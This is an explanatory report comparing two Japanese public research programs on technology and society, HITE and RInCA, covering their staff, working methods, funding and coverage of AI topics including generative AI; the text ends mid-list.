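# From HITE to RInCA: the legacy of a Japanese research program on AI and society

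## What were HITE and RInCA, and in what sense did one succeed the other?

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) was a Japanese public funding program for research on how people and information technology, especially artificial intelligence, can adapt to each other. It ran from April 2016 to March 2024. Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA) is a broader program on the ethical, legal and social aspects of all emerging technologies, from AI to cultured meat. It began in April 2020 and is due to end in 2028. Both belong to the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), a center within the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a national research funder.

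RISTEX funds projects in which natural scientists, scholars from the humanities and social sciences, and people outside academia work together on a social question. According to *2026年度募集説明会* (2026), a RISTEX briefing for applicants on its calls for proposals, it funds them as commissioned research under contract. The program supervisor, an outside academic, selects the projects with a group of advisers and can later change, merge or stop them. A supervisor's stated aims therefore matter more than they would for an ordinary academic grant.

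Both programs draw on two imported ideas. One is ELSI, the ethical, legal and social implications (or issues) of science and technology. Kaori Karasawa, the social psychologist who supervises RInCA, traces the idea to the US Human Genome Project of 1990 in the program's mid-term activity report, 唐沢 (Karasawa, 2023), *科学技術の倫理的・法制度的・社会的課題（ELSI）への包括的実践研究開発プログラム 中間評価用資料*. The project's two government sponsors spent 3 to 5 percent of each year's budget on studying how genome science might affect people while the science was still under way. Later American programs copied the arrangement.

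Responsible research and innovation (RRI) grew out of ELSI and European experiments with public participation. It aims to bring social concerns and affected people into research early, when developers can still change course. The European Union's Horizon 2020 program (2014 to 2020) applied RRI to all its goals, under the headings of public engagement, open access, gender, ethics and science education.

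### Two kinds of program

RISTEX divides its programs into two kinds by where the problem comes from. A problem-solving program addresses a problem that people already suffer from or have to deal with, and is expected to produce a working model that other towns or organizations can adopt. A "socialization of technology" program starts from a new technology and studies how it will affect society. Its projects are supposed to give policymakers options and create places where people can discuss them.

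HITE dealt with problems that lay in the future. Its supervisor, Jiro Kokuryo, a professor of policy management at Keio University, explained the practical difficulty of this in the program's final activity report, 國領 (Kokuryo, 2023), *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料*. The people a future problem will affect may not know that they have a stake in it, so someone has to tell them.

Researchers found the distinction hard to follow as well. Problem-solving programs were the norm at RISTEX in 2016, and many of the 67 applications to HITE's first call proposed to use information technology to solve a social problem. Kokuryo's team instead wanted research that would reveal the problems information technology causes. The team rewrote the guidelines for the second call. The new subject was the social issues that arise as machines learn and decide without their makers' direct involvement, so that people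 have to rethink the human role in systems that combine people and machines.

### HITE: najimi and the co-evolution platform

RISTEX began planning HITE in January 2015, during what Kokuryo calls the third AI boom. Deep learning had started to work, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated in a 2013 paper that 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers, and the Japanese press was writing a lot about the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence.

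RISTEX staff interviewed 72 experts. JST slides list 27 scholars from the humanities and social sciences, 19 information scientists and 22 people from business and elsewhere, which accounts for only 68 of them. The interviewers asked each person to draw their view of a society full of AI on a chart, with optimism and pessimism on one axis and large and small change on the other. The drawings varied widely. RISTEX concluded that the benefits and risks of the technology were still too unclear for experts to assess alone, and that research should include the views of many kinds of people from the start. Japan had few researchers who could do this and no standing forum for it.

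Several ministries were setting up councils on AI at the time. Kokuryo argued that these councils mostly deliberated, and that a separate program was needed to supply them with continuing research. The education and science ministry issued HITE's goal on 11 April 2016, and the program started on 28 April.

HITE was to work toward a society in which information technology and people have reached *najimi*, an everyday Japanese word for a comfortable mutual fit, like that between a person and a well-worn tool. RISTEX's English page *About HITE R&D Focus Area* translates it as "a harmonious relationship". Kokuryo's team deliberately left the word undefined and had every applicant say what it meant, then asked again when the project ended. They did not want to fix one ideal society in advance and derive the problems from it, because they wanted to re-examine, among other things, the norms behind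 any such ideal.

About a third of the projects that had finished by late 2023 described najimi as a moving balance that people have to maintain. In the program's final definition, najimi means that technical development and the improvement of society go forward together as a matter of course, and that people can resolve conflicts between a technology and the society they want, or at least have the means to. At a closing meeting, some participants thought this came close to AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Kokuryo agreed that the two are related but left the comparison for later work.

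HITE planned to get there through a "co-evolution platform", a lasting arrangement for spotting a technology's social effects early and reporting them to its developers, while laws, institutions and public understanding also adjusted. The original idea had been to fit technology into society, but Kokuryo's team came to think that both would have to change, hence the term "co-evolution". The form of the platform was still undecided in 2016.

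HITE held four calls for proposals, one a year from 2016 to 2019, and funded 24 projects and 10 feasibility studies, which were small grants for teams to spend about half a year preparing a full proposal. Direct costs came to about 787 million yen, including 26 million for the feasibility studies. The largest project, on AI and the labor market, received 67 million yen, and the smallest received just under 16 million.

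The fourth call, issued jointly with two British research councils, was an addition to the original plan. RISTEX extended HITE from the usual six years to eight to accommodate the call's six projects. Without the call, the program would have closed in March 2022.

### RInCA: all emerging technologies

Karasawa became supervisor in April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. The first call opened on 1 May. In a notice, AMED (2020), Japan's medical research funder, introduced RInCA as a new program for that fiscal year.

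RInCA aims to develop what it calls practical collaborative models for RRI. A project should identify a technology's ethical, legal and social issues early, work with the people developing it, and report findings to them soon enough to influence its development. Other teams should then be able to reuse the project's methods. Each project must also state what values its technology serves and what kind of society it leads to, which the program calls the articulation of fundamental questions.

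AI is one of many subjects in RInCA, which covers information technology, the life sciences, nanotechnology and materials, and energy and the environment. The program also examines past cases, such as industrial pollution and the Fukushima nuclear accident, in which people asked questions of science that it could not answer alone. Early projects include studies of self-driving vehicles, flying cars, decarbonization, genetic discrimination and treatment of the fetus in the womb.

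COVID-19 was the main influence on the first year. At the ministry's request, the first call gave priority to research on new infectious diseases, and three of the six projects and one of the twelve feasibility studies chosen were about the pandemic. Karasawa's team dropped the priority in 2021, but the pandemic remained part of the program's rationale as a case in which a whole country had to rethink the relationship between science and society.

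Karasawa also connects RInCA to a change in the law. In its first substantive revision in 25 years, Japan's Basic Act on Science and Technology became the Basic Act on Science, Technology and Innovation. The new act covers work that belongs only to the humanities and social sciences, which the old one had excluded, and makes the creation of innovation one of its aims. The government plan that followed called for more attention to ELSI. But the new act took effect in April 2021, a year after RInCA had begun, so it is more useful for understanding how the program fits into national policy than for understanding why RISTEX started it.

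RInCA originally had no end date. In 2022, RISTEX set the end date as 2028, according to a note at the back of the evaluation committee's mid-term review, *科学技術の倫理的・法制度的・社会的課題(ELSI)への包括的実践研究開発プログラム 中間評価報告書* (RISTEX, 2023). This presumably means fiscal year 2028, since the newest projects run until March 2029.

In its first three calls, from 2020 to 2022, RInCA funded 17 projects and 22 feasibility studies, with planned direct costs of about 729 million yen. That is close to HITE's total, but RInCA covered a far wider range of technologies. The program has slowed since. The project list kept by Karasawa's program shows three new projects in 2023, three in 2024 and two in 2025, but no new feasibility studies. This brings the total to 25 projects.

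Applications to RInCA fell from 68 in 2020 to 41 in each of the next two years. In 2025 there were 15, according to JST's *社会技術研究開発事業における2025年度新規採択プロジェクトの決定について* (2025), though that call was for full projects only. Grants also shrank. The first calls offered around 15 million yen a year per project. RISTEX's *Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA) Call for R&D Proposals* (2025) offered 6 to 12 million, and the application form, JST's *社会技術研究開発事業 研究開発プロジェクト提案書* (2025), capped the total at 36 million. In 2026 RInCA is still running under Karasawa but has no call for proposals.

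| | HITE | RInCA |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2016 to March 2024 | April 2020 to 2028 (planned) |
| Supervisor | Jiro Kokuryo | Kaori Karasawa |
| Subject | AI and other information technology | All emerging technologies |
| Calls | 2016 to 2019 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Projects | 24 | 25 |
| Feasibility studies | 10 | 22 |
| Direct costs | 787 million yen | 729 million yen (first three calls) |

### Is RInCA HITE's successor?

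RInCA clearly succeeded HITE in one respect, as the program through which researchers could apply for RISTEX money for work on the ethics of AI. HITE's last call was in 2019 and RInCA's first was in 2020, with no gap or overlap between them. The two programs ran side by side for four years, two of which came from the British extension, but for most of that time HITE was only supporting existing projects. The extension was not a response to RInCA, since JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業（社会技術研究開発）の実施状況（令和元年度）*, an overview of fiscal 2019, already lists HITE as ending in fiscal 2023.

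The case for a formal succession is much weaker. The best evidence for it is a phrase in the evaluation committee's final review of HITE, RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価報告書* (2024). The committee praised HITE's cooperation with large technology programs and hoped to see the same in "RInCA and other later areas". The Japanese word for "later" (*kōzoku*) can also mean "succeeding", but the remark is made in passing and covers other programs besides RInCA. The same eight people had evaluated RInCA four months earlier. In that review, they credited RISTEX with pioneering work on ELSI before RInCA but did not name HITE.

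Karasawa traces RInCA's origins from the Human Genome Project through European RRI to the revised Basic Act, without including HITE. Her survey of comparable efforts in Japan covers the Science Council of Japan, the government's Moonshot research program, AMED and two private foundations, but also omits HITE, another RISTEX program. The RISTEX website presents the two programs side by side, HITE for information technology and RInCA for emerging technologies in general, and does not describe either as following from the other.

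RInCA's original design also looks more like an attempt to give ELSI research a permanent home at RISTEX than a replacement for a program on AI. HITE was a "focus area" with a fixed term, while RInCA began as an open-ended program with its own section in JST's rules. The planners may well have had HITE in mind anyway. Karasawa mentions workshops and study meetings before the launch, which most of RInCA's future advisers attended, but not what anyone there said about HITE. The minutes could show whether HITE shaped the planners' thinking. The programs share some people and ways of working, which is evidence of continuity but not of a decision to continue HITE.

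In December 2023, when RInCA was more than three years old, Kokuryo still wrote as if the succession were unsettled, reporting that the co-evolution platform "needs to be carried on somewhere." An independent association would need a strong and steady sponsor, which did not seem realistic. University chairs would depend on each university, and a permanent research body inside JST or RISTEX was unlikely. Kokuryo therefore asked for continued RISTEX funding for programs similar to HITE.

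Part of the argument was that Japan's AI diplomacy needs researchers who can stay involved in the international debate on AI rules for years, because government officials change posts often. Many of the researchers doing this work were volunteers. Kokuryo also wanted programs separate from the big technology projects, because an ELSI team inside such a project has less freedom in how it works.

The request does not mention RInCA, although the same report describes a joint meeting meant to connect HITE's network of researchers to it. The request could still be read as a plea for more of what RInCA does, since Kokuryo counted ELSI research as the same type of work as HITE's and wanted the funding to reach other technologies, such as gene editing.

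The evaluators backed the request in April 2024. RISTEX's committee saw high value in continued funding that would build on HITE's results, noted that few people in Japan work in the field, and suggested that RISTEX act as a hub instead of only funding separate projects. RInCA has taken on five projects since then. RISTEX also runs a program on trust in the information society, which covers some of the same topics as HITE and for which it chose three projects in 2025. Neither RInCA nor this program is open to new proposals in 2026. RISTEX's guidelines for the year, *2026年度（令和8年度）公募要領＜共通事項＞* (2026), cover two other programs, one on systems of care and one on sustainable development.

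## Which people and working methods carried over from HITE to RInCA?

RInCA took on a few of HITE's researchers but none of its managers. Kokuryo names 15 people who ran or advised HITE over the years, Karasawa names 13 for RInCA, and no one is on both lists. The two programs' working methods look much more alike, although many of them may be standard practice at RISTEX.

### People

Hiroshi Nakagawa, an AI researcher at the research institute RIKEN, came closest to working in both RISTEX programs. From January 2020 to March 2023, Nakagawa led one of HITE's six joint projects with British teams, on how to protect privacy, agency and trust in ways that work across cultures when people live with AI. Nakagawa also became a RInCA adviser in April 2020 and held both roles for three years. Yuko Harayama, an emeritus professor at Tohoku University who had chaired the Japanese side of the board that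 chose the six projects, became a RInCA adviser in the same month as Nakagawa.

Only two of the 30 people who led a project or feasibility study from RInCA's first three calls, Ryuma Shineha and Hirotaka Osawa, also led a HITE project. But 19 of HITE's 24 projects were still running when RInCA's first call opened, so many of their leaders may not have needed a second grant. RInCA also sought work on many technologies that HITE did not cover. Kokuryo and Karasawa list only the project leaders, so there may be more links among team members.

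Osawa, an engineer then at the University of Tsukuba, led a HITE project on AI in "design fiction" from 2018 to 2022. The project worked on science fiction prototyping, in which people use ideas from science fiction to sketch a possible future. Kokuryo counts this among HITE's most important methods for spotting issues early, and reports that it has led to joint research with companies. In 2022 Osawa became president of Japan's science fiction writers' club, which has issued recommendations on generative AI.

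Osawa's 3 million yen RInCA feasibility study looked at how science fiction prototyping could promote RRI. AI no longer appeared in the title. The study began in October 2021, when the HITE project still had six months to run. It had not led to a full RInCA project by the end of the 2022 call.

People from RInCA also spoke at HITE's public seminars. Mikihito Tanaka, who led a RInCA project on experts and the media during the pandemic, took part in a seminar on "post-truth" in March 2021. That October, Karasawa joined Kokuryo and several HITE researchers at a seminar on whether digital technology can become a tool that is "just right". The two programs had no managers in common, but their supervisors were in contact by RInCA's second year.

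### Molecular robotics

The best example of work that carried over from HITE to RInCA is the work on molecular robots, tiny machines built from biological molecules such as DNA. They might one day work inside the body, which raises safety questions, and someone could turn them into weapons.

Akihiko Konagaya, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, led a team of engineers who had helped to start molecular robotics in Japan. At a conference in the United States, he had seen researchers study the ethical and social side of a technology while others were still developing it. He looked for someone in Japan to do the same for molecular robots but found no one, so he applied to HITE in 2016 to meet scholars from the humanities and social sciences.

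Shineha, then at Seijo University, applied separately to the same call. The team came from science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society affect each other. They had worked on genetically modified crops and nanotechnology but had few contacts among information technology researchers, so HITE gave them only a feasibility study at first.

Konagaya received one too, and HITE arranged for the teams to meet, with their advisers present. Shineha's team chose molecular robots as a test case. In 2017 both teams won funding for full projects, 29.4 million yen for Shineha's and 26.5 million for Konagaya's.

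Their shared method was real-time technology assessment, which the American policy scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002. Like RRI, it starts while the technology is still in development. Kokuryo and Karasawa describe Shineha's version only in outline, but it went roughly like this:

1. The team analyzes media coverage and uses forecasting methods to find issues the technology might raise.
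2. It brings developers, other specialists and members of the public together to discuss these issues and suggest others.
3. It goes through the results with the technology's researchers and agrees on a list of issues.
4. The researchers use the list in their own rules and in later discussions with the public.

Under HITE, the two teams produced guidelines for developing molecular robots, which researchers in the field were themselves meant to apply. Kokuryo presents this as one of four leading examples of najimi in practice.

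The pairing continued in RInCA with a new partner on the robotics side. Shineha, who had moved to Osaka University, won funding in 2020 for a project to develop a more general method of RRI assessment for early-stage technologies. Ken Komiya, an assistant professor in the same school as Konagaya, received funding for a feasibility study that year and a full project in 2021, on how molecular robotics researchers can govern themselves. Each project received a little over 40 million yen, far more than its HITE equivalent.

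Together the two teams held public workshops on possible uses of molecular robots and discussed them with researchers in the field. They identified 17 ethical, legal and social issues and published them in an "ELSI NOTE" as a basic tool for anyone introducing the technology. Science communicators at Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, also helped them talk with members of the public.

The teams also studied how molecular robotics researchers in Japan had drawn up ethical principles for their field and come to accept them. The principles probably owe something to the HITE guidelines, but Karasawa does not mention the earlier projects. At the suggestion of younger researchers, Shineha's team recorded the conversations between scientists and ELSI researchers as an anthropologist would.

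Karasawa sees all this as directly connected to work in the laboratory. It shows that social scientists and engineers kept working together for years after HITE introduced them, as HITE had hoped. It is harder to tell whether the robots will differ as a result, because neither supervisor gives an example of a laboratory that changed its plans.

### Feasibility studies, advisers and meetings

Both programs used feasibility studies to improve promising but unfinished proposals. Half of HITE's studies from 2016 and 2017 became projects (three of six and two of four). By 2022, half of RInCA's studies from 2020 and 2021 had also become projects (six of twelve and three of six).

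However, feasibility studies led to 9 of the 11 projects RInCA chose in 2021 and 2022, compared with 5 of the 13 HITE chose in 2017 and 2018. (Karasawa's text gives three such projects for 2021, but the project list shows four.) Karasawa's team worried that applicants without a feasibility study would lose interest in applying. Some advisers also found half a year too short to advise properly.

Each project had its own advisers, two or three in HITE and two in RInCA. RInCA extended this arrangement to feasibility studies and had the advisers write to the supervisor after every site visit. The programs' activity reports use almost identical words to describe how advisers were matched to projects, which suggests that RISTEX staff carried the practice, or at least the paperwork, from one program to the next.

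Researchers valued meeting each other even more than they valued their advisers. In 2018, Keiichiro Tahara and Kohei Kikuchi surveyed 57 project members about the program's activities for HITE's mid-term evaluation, and 49 replied. Thirty-eight said HITE had influenced how they carried out their projects. Asked to pick up to three activities that had influenced them most, 21 chose whole-program meetings such as HITE's residential camps, 12 chose contact with their advisers, and 9 chose progress meetings.

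The survey covers only the first two years of projects, and the responses were not all favorable. Three of the 11 advisers felt they did not communicate much with their projects, and one researcher was shocked to learn that HITE did not give credit for academic research as such.

Until the pandemic, HITE held a yearly camp that everyone in the program attended. Participants discussed the talks on the messaging service Slack as they happened, so that specialists in the audience could answer questions too. RInCA also holds a yearly meeting of all its projects, which was fully online in 2020 and partly online in 2021 and 2022. Since November 2020, it has used Slack as a permanent channel between projects, advisers and managers, with a separate space for each project.

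These similarities don't necessarily mean that RInCA took its methods from HITE. Karasawa writes that RInCA had little time to prepare its first call and based its selection process on the standard methods of RISTEX's other programs. HITE was one of those programs, but nothing indicates that it was the main model. Bringing separate teams together was more distinctive of HITE, and RInCA seems to have done less of it. In 2023 RISTEX's evaluation committee praised RInCA's close support for projects but asked it to do more to compare them and identify what they had in common.

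### The magazines

HITE used its magazine to bring researchers together. From the start, Kokuryo's team had wanted to fund a project to collect HITE's results and present them to the public, but had trouble finding one. They hired Arina Tsukada, an editor and curator who works across art and science, to produce a series of booklets. Tsukada also worked on HITE's website and logo, and had come up with the program's Japanese name.

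The booklets contained interviews and three-way conversations between researchers from different projects. In one, specialists in psychology, law and philosophy discussed who is responsible when AI causes an accident. They found a common problem in criminal law, which assumes that a person with free will controls a thing. Kokuryo says such conversations led to closer cooperation between the projects.

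In 2018 HITE funded a media project led by Masahiko Shoji of the International University of Japan, with Tsukada on the team. The project cost 46.5 million yen, ran until HITE closed, and turned discussions among researchers, developers and media producers into manga, animation and websites. In November 2021 it held END, an exhibition about death and technology that covered what happens to people's data when they die and the use of AI to stage "reunions" with the dead. The railway company Tokyu organized a second version in 2022, which drew nearly 10,000 visitors.

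RInCA has published a magazine, the *RInCA Journal*, every year since the program's first year. The third issue, *ELSI/RRI Information Magazine 03* (郷田, 今井 and 小林 [Goda, Imai and Kobayashi], 2023), reports on a presentation of the COVID-19 projects, where a graduate student and a freelance editor questioned the researchers. It also covers the 2022 whole-program meeting and a discussion between Shineha and speakers on the data business, and introduces the projects and advisers. JST staff planned the issue with consultants from the accounting firm EY, and the credits do not list Tsukada. The *Journal* mostly reports on what the program has already done, whereas HITE also used its booklets to start new work.

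### The joint meeting

Kokuryo planned a formal handover of HITE's contacts. The last HITE camp, in the fiscal year ending in March 2024, was to be a joint meeting of RISTEX's three ELSI teams: HITE, RInCA and the genome ethics study group, which was working on case studies of genome synthesis.

The meeting had not yet happened when Kokuryo described it in December 2023, and it is unclear whether it took place. HITE had held a separate public reunion on 3 December to look back over its eight years. Even if the joint meeting went ahead, it came very late, after RInCA had chosen most of its projects and most of HITE's had finished.

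### Asking what a technology is for

RInCA's most original method is the articulation of fundamental questions. HITE did something similar when it asked its projects about najimi, but it promised to keep the answers confidential so that researchers would speak freely, and published only a summary. RInCA made the questioning a separate activity with its own staff, and publishes an analysis of the answers.

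Noburu Notomi, a philosopher, leads the team in charge. The other members are Tasuku Mizuno, a lawyer, Shintaro Nishikawa, who works in business, and Kazuhisa Todayama, who joined specifically for this work. They interview the researchers from every project, who fill in a questionnaire beforehand. The questionnaire asks what future society the project envisions, why that society would be desirable, and whether a different one might be too. It also asks what dystopia the project could lead to, which of the answers are particular to Japan, and whether they contain values that apply elsewhere. Finally, the researchers must write a question for the public, in about three lines that a high-school student could understand.

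The team picked out the main issues from the interviews with the 2020 and 2021 projects and arranged them in an "ELSI keyword map", which is on RInCA's website. Karasawa hopes that the map will record the program's thinking, help projects find questions they have missed, and give researchers and the public something to discuss together. By August 2023, no one had tried the map with the public, and RInCA's researchers had suggested many changes.

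Karasawa also admits that RInCA had not funded any project devoted mainly to what kind of society people should want. Some researchers had proposed such work, but their proposals scored lower than those that promised practical results. HITE had been more open to conceptual research. From 2017 its calls had a category for concepts that could form the basis for a dialogue, and it funded philosophers to work on responsibility and on AI and virtue. Karasawa suggested that RISTEX commission a team every few years to study the social values of the time, and the evaluators strongly agreed.

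The evaluators praised the articulation work and called the interviews an excellent idea, though they wanted RInCA to track their effects. Their main criticism was that RInCA had explained its approach well but not what it wanted to achieve by the end. They asked what people should understand about science and society once the program was over, and how ELSI work would become routine in research. One concrete goal they suggested was for JST to build ELSI work into its own research funding. They also noted that RInCA had produced few findings specific to Japan, although such findings were supposed to set the program apart.

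RInCA's vocabulary was another problem. The evaluators pointed out that only a small circle knew the terms ELSI, RRI and RInCA, and that the first two have no simple Japanese equivalent. They found the *RInCA Journal* inward-looking, even in its title, and doubted that anyone outside the program would read it. HITE had an advantage because najimi was at least a familiar word.

There seems to have been no formal reply to these criticisms. RInCA has kept trying to reach companies. *R4D Director Makoto Tago Presents at RInCA Cross Talk 2024*, published by the research arm of the online marketplace Mercari, describes an October 2024 event that offered tips for incorporating ELSI and RRI into innovation. RInCA was already working with Tago before the evaluation, when he appeared with Shineha in the *Journal*'s third issue. The event became the cover story of the fifth issue in April 2025, and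 the magazine was still called the *RInCA Journal*.

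## How much of HITE's work on AI does RInCA continue?

RInCA continues only a small part of HITE's work on AI. HITE was mainly about AI, whereas roughly a fifth of RInCA's 25 projects have a clear connection to AI, and only one has AI in its title. Some of HITE's themes, such as personal data, reappear in RInCA as part of research on a particular use of technology, but others, above all the effect of AI on jobs, do not.

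### HITE's themes

Five projects illustrate HITE's range. Kazuya Matsuura, a philosopher, studied who is responsible for what autonomous machines do. Minoru Asada, a roboticist, looked at whether the law could treat an AI system as a person. Isamu Yamamoto, an economist, studied AI and work. Koichi Hashida, a computer scientist, worked on personal data, and Takayuki Suzuki, another philosopher, worked on the philosophy of AI.

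HITE's work on personal data has the most successors in RInCA. In RInCA's first year, Shigeto Yonemura, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, received 43.8 million yen to study the use of mobile phone technology against infectious diseases. Later projects deal with data about schoolchildren and the fair use of genetic information. Each project covers one kind of data in one setting, whereas HITE treated personal data as a subject of its own.

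On responsibility, the closest match is a project on automated driving led by Kimihiko Nakano, an engineer at the University of Tokyo. It studied how people react when a self-driving car causes an accident or breaks a rule, a narrower and more practical question than Matsuura's.

RInCA has done less on legal personhood and the philosophy of AI. In 2020 it gave Shigeru Taguchi, a philosopher at Hokkaido University, 5 million yen for a feasibility study on the ethics of creating artificial agents. Taguchi planned a platform where people could analyze and debate the subject, but the study did not lead to a full project.

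RInCA does not continue HITE's research on AI and jobs. HITE gave its largest grant to research on AI and the labor market, but no title among RInCA's 25 projects and 22 feasibility studies mentions jobs or employment.

### Counting RInCA's AI projects

The number of AI projects in RInCA depends on the counting rule. Here, a project counts if its title names AI or a technology that normally relies on it. This will miss any project that deals with AI but whose title names neither. The table sorts all the projects on Karasawa's list by their main subject.

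| Main subject, judging by title | Chosen 2020–2022 | Chosen 2023–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, robots and digital data | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Other transport | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Medicine and the life sciences | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Climate, cities, media and general methods | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 25 |

Five of the six projects in the first row meet the rule. Makoto Usami's, on autonomy and relationships, is the only one with AI in its title. The others are Nakano's on automated driving, Kei Kano's on educational data, Yasuo Deguchi's on smart communities, and Tatsuhiko Inatani's on robots that live with people. The sixth project, Yonemura's on phone data, does not meet the rule. A 2024 project by Takashi Hikasa on who has priority in "mixed traffic" might also belong if some of the vehicles drive themselves, but that isn't clear from the title.

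Four of the 17 RInCA projects chosen up to 2022 involve AI, as do one or two of the eight chosen since. The four early ones had planned direct costs of about 155 million yen, around a fifth of what HITE spent in total. Since 2023 RInCA has focused mostly on medicine and biology, with projects on stem cells, regenerative medicine, engineered organisms, brain technology and viruses.

Most of the AI projects have also reached their planned end dates. Nakano's ran until March 2024, Usami's until March 2025, and Kano's and Deguchi's until March 2026. Inatani's is due to end in March 2027. RInCA can extend a project by up to two years if an evaluation suggests that its results could spread further. If no project is extended, Hikasa's will be the only one left with even a possible link to AI.

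### What the AI projects did

Nakano's project has the best-documented results. According to Karasawa's mid-term report, the team held workshops and philosophical discussions with members of the public, including blind and partially sighted people and others at particular risk in traffic. It also ran an international survey on what makes people willing to accept self-driving cars and how they respond to accidents and violations. The team used this work and a review of developments abroad to list ethical, legal and social issues, which it raised with the technology's developers and at meetings of companies, academics and officials.

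The team then wrote a code of conduct for a society that accepts self-driving cars, to work out what rules such a society would need. It also made a traffic version of *sugoroku*, a traditional Japanese board game, for members of the public of high-school age and above. Karasawa credits these activities with improving public understanding of the cars and the issues they raise, but doesn't say how anyone measured the improvement. The report also doesn't name a design or regulation that changed as a result.

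Usami's project comes closest to HITE's interests, but much less is on record about it. Usami, a professor at Kyoto University, received 40.8 million yen. The project's English title is "Autonomy and Affinity in AI Development and Use". The more informative Japanese title describes a theoretical analysis of autonomy and relationships in the development and use of AI, followed by practical application. The project was the only one of the five chosen in 2021 that had not started as a feasibility study.

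Karasawa's mid-term report, from August 2023, has no results from Usami's project, which still had 19 months to run. It does have some results from two other projects chosen in the same year, on molecular robots and on past pandemics. Those two had already had half a year of preparation, which may explain the difference.

Autonomy matters to RInCA beyond this one project. In RISTEX's 2025 call for proposals, Karasawa warns that technology can control people's behavior whether or not anyone intends it to, and that too much control could threaten their autonomy or lead to "backlash or despair". In 2021 RInCA also funded a feasibility study by Eisuke Nakazawa, a bioethicist at the University of Tokyo, to map the issues raised by technologies that manipulate human decisions, but that study did not become a project either.

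Kano's and Deguchi's projects each grew out of a 3-million-yen feasibility study. Kano, a professor of education at Shiga University, first identified the issues that arise when educational software uses student data. The full project was to develop and test responses. Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, began with the ethics of smart cities and went on to test a model of "four-dimensional co-creation" for communities that adopt smart technology. Both projects had been running for less than a year when Karasawa's report was written, and it gives no findings from them.

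Inatani's RInCA project is the most direct link between the two programs' work on AI. Under HITE, Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, led one of six joint projects with British teams. It studied how to divide legal responsibility in a society that includes AI. The RInCA project, which began in October 2023, draws on several disciplines to study the issues that arise when people form intimate relationships with "co-habitant" robots, a subject close to HITE's idea of najimi.

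### Generative AI

Neither program has funded a project with generative AI in its title. HITE's last call was in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. RInCA's 2022 projects began in October 2022, just before the release.

JST's announcement of the 2022 call had two lists of technologies, neither of which included generative AI. The first covered technologies already coming into use, including AI, automated driving, the metaverse, digital fabrication and genome editing. The second gave examples of technologies whose effects researchers should try to anticipate: synthetic biology, the use of data science to discover materials, human augmentation and climate engineering.

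In December 2023, RISTEX's evaluation committee wrote that RInCA's portfolio and keywords hardly reflected problems that had emerged in the previous six months to a year, such as generative AI. This was a little harsh on the portfolio, since the version under review covered only projects chosen before ChatGPT came out. The criticism of the keywords was stronger. Karasawa's team had compiled the chart of technologies and issues it publishes to give applicants ideas from reports by the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), JST's in-house think tank. The evaluators suggested also using other sources and asking people dealing directly with these issues.

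By April 2025, RISTEX's call included generative AI. The guidelines grouped it with brain technology and synthetic biology, as a field whose specific issues "have not yet become apparent" and which researchers should therefore study in advance. They put the use of AI to support decisions in a different group, of technologies whose problems are already clear and need solutions. Generative AI is an odd fit for the first group, because the sentence that puts it there also describes its use as rapidly expanding, and people were already arguing about copyright, fake images and cheating in schools.

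The mention did not lead to a project. The two that RInCA chose in 2025 are on brain technology and viral infections.

### Should RInCA have set priorities?

Karasawa's team asked for proposals on COVID-19 in 2020 but decided against priority fields after that first year, because it feared that stressing one field would discourage people with ideas in others. It therefore did not make a similar request for generative AI. It added keywords to the chart and used briefings for applicants to encourage proposals in neglected fields.

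This gentler approach had mixed results. In 2022, the team added the metaverse to the chart and funded a feasibility study on it. It also received its first successful proposal on gender and innovation, a topic it had added in 2021. But its appeals for proposals on nanotechnology and materials had produced no projects by the end of the 2021 call. The approach probably became weaker after 2022, when RInCA stopped funding feasibility studies. The metaverse and gender topics had both entered the program through these studies, which suited new subjects on which few teams were ready to propose three years of research.

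The evaluators wanted RInCA first to decide where it hoped ELSI work would become established, which would show what was missing from its portfolio. If this revealed important topics, they wanted RInCA to reconsider whether to prioritize them in its calls. They did not tell the program to make generative AI a priority.

The 2020 call gives some support to the evaluators. It had a priority field and drew 35 applications for full projects, compared with 29 and 24 in the next two years, which had no priority field. The novelty of the program and the urgency of the pandemic may explain much of the difference, but there is little sign that the priority put other applicants off. The call also produced research that officials could use quickly. Mikihito Tanaka's team interviewed groups of people about life in the pandemic and their attitudes to vaccines. Its findings went to the health ministry's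 COVID-19 advisory board several times as official documents.

On the other hand, pandemic research took half of the project places in 2020. In 2025 RInCA planned to choose only about two projects, so a priority for generative AI could have taken half or all of the places. Karasawa's worry about other fields makes more sense for a program that small. But a small program that covers every emerging technology will also miss important ones if it lets applicants choose the subjects. Reserving a place for one small study of generative AI in 2023 or 2024 would have been a reasonable compromise.

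It may now be too late for RInCA to take up more of HITE's work on AI. RISTEX's 2026 briefing lists no RInCA call this year, the first gap since the program began. RISTEX has not ruled out another call, but RInCA is due to end in 2028 and its projects usually run for three years or more, so any new project would probably have to be short.

### The digital social trust program

Another RISTEX program, called "digital social trust" for short, has taken up some of the questions about generative AI. It began in 2023 under the supervision of Harumichi Yuasa, a professor at Meiji University. Its full name is "Trust formation from social aspects in the information society" (RISTEX, *Solution-Driven Co-creative R&D Program for SDGs (SOLVE for SDGs)*, 2025).

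CRDS had been studying the subject since 2021. In the report of a January 2023 symposium, it argued that trust used to depend on knowing people face to face and on shared rules, and that these no longer cover much of what people do online. People rely on systems too complex for them to understand, and the techniques for deceiving them have improved. CRDS expected the problem to affect whether people accept self-driving cars, AI agents and communication robots.

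The program's managers discussed generative AI from the first year. At a 2023 symposium, Kazuhiro Taira, one of the advisers, spoke about the distrust surrounding ChatGPT, and Yuasa spoke about threats to elections and public opinion. That year, JST announced that the program had chosen four projects from the 25 applications to its first call. The third call, in 2025, drew 15 applications for three places. JST reported that the proposals came from fields as varied as politics, economics and clinical psychology, and attributed this variety to generative AI, which had widened the range of social problems online.

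The three projects chosen in 2025 are as follows:

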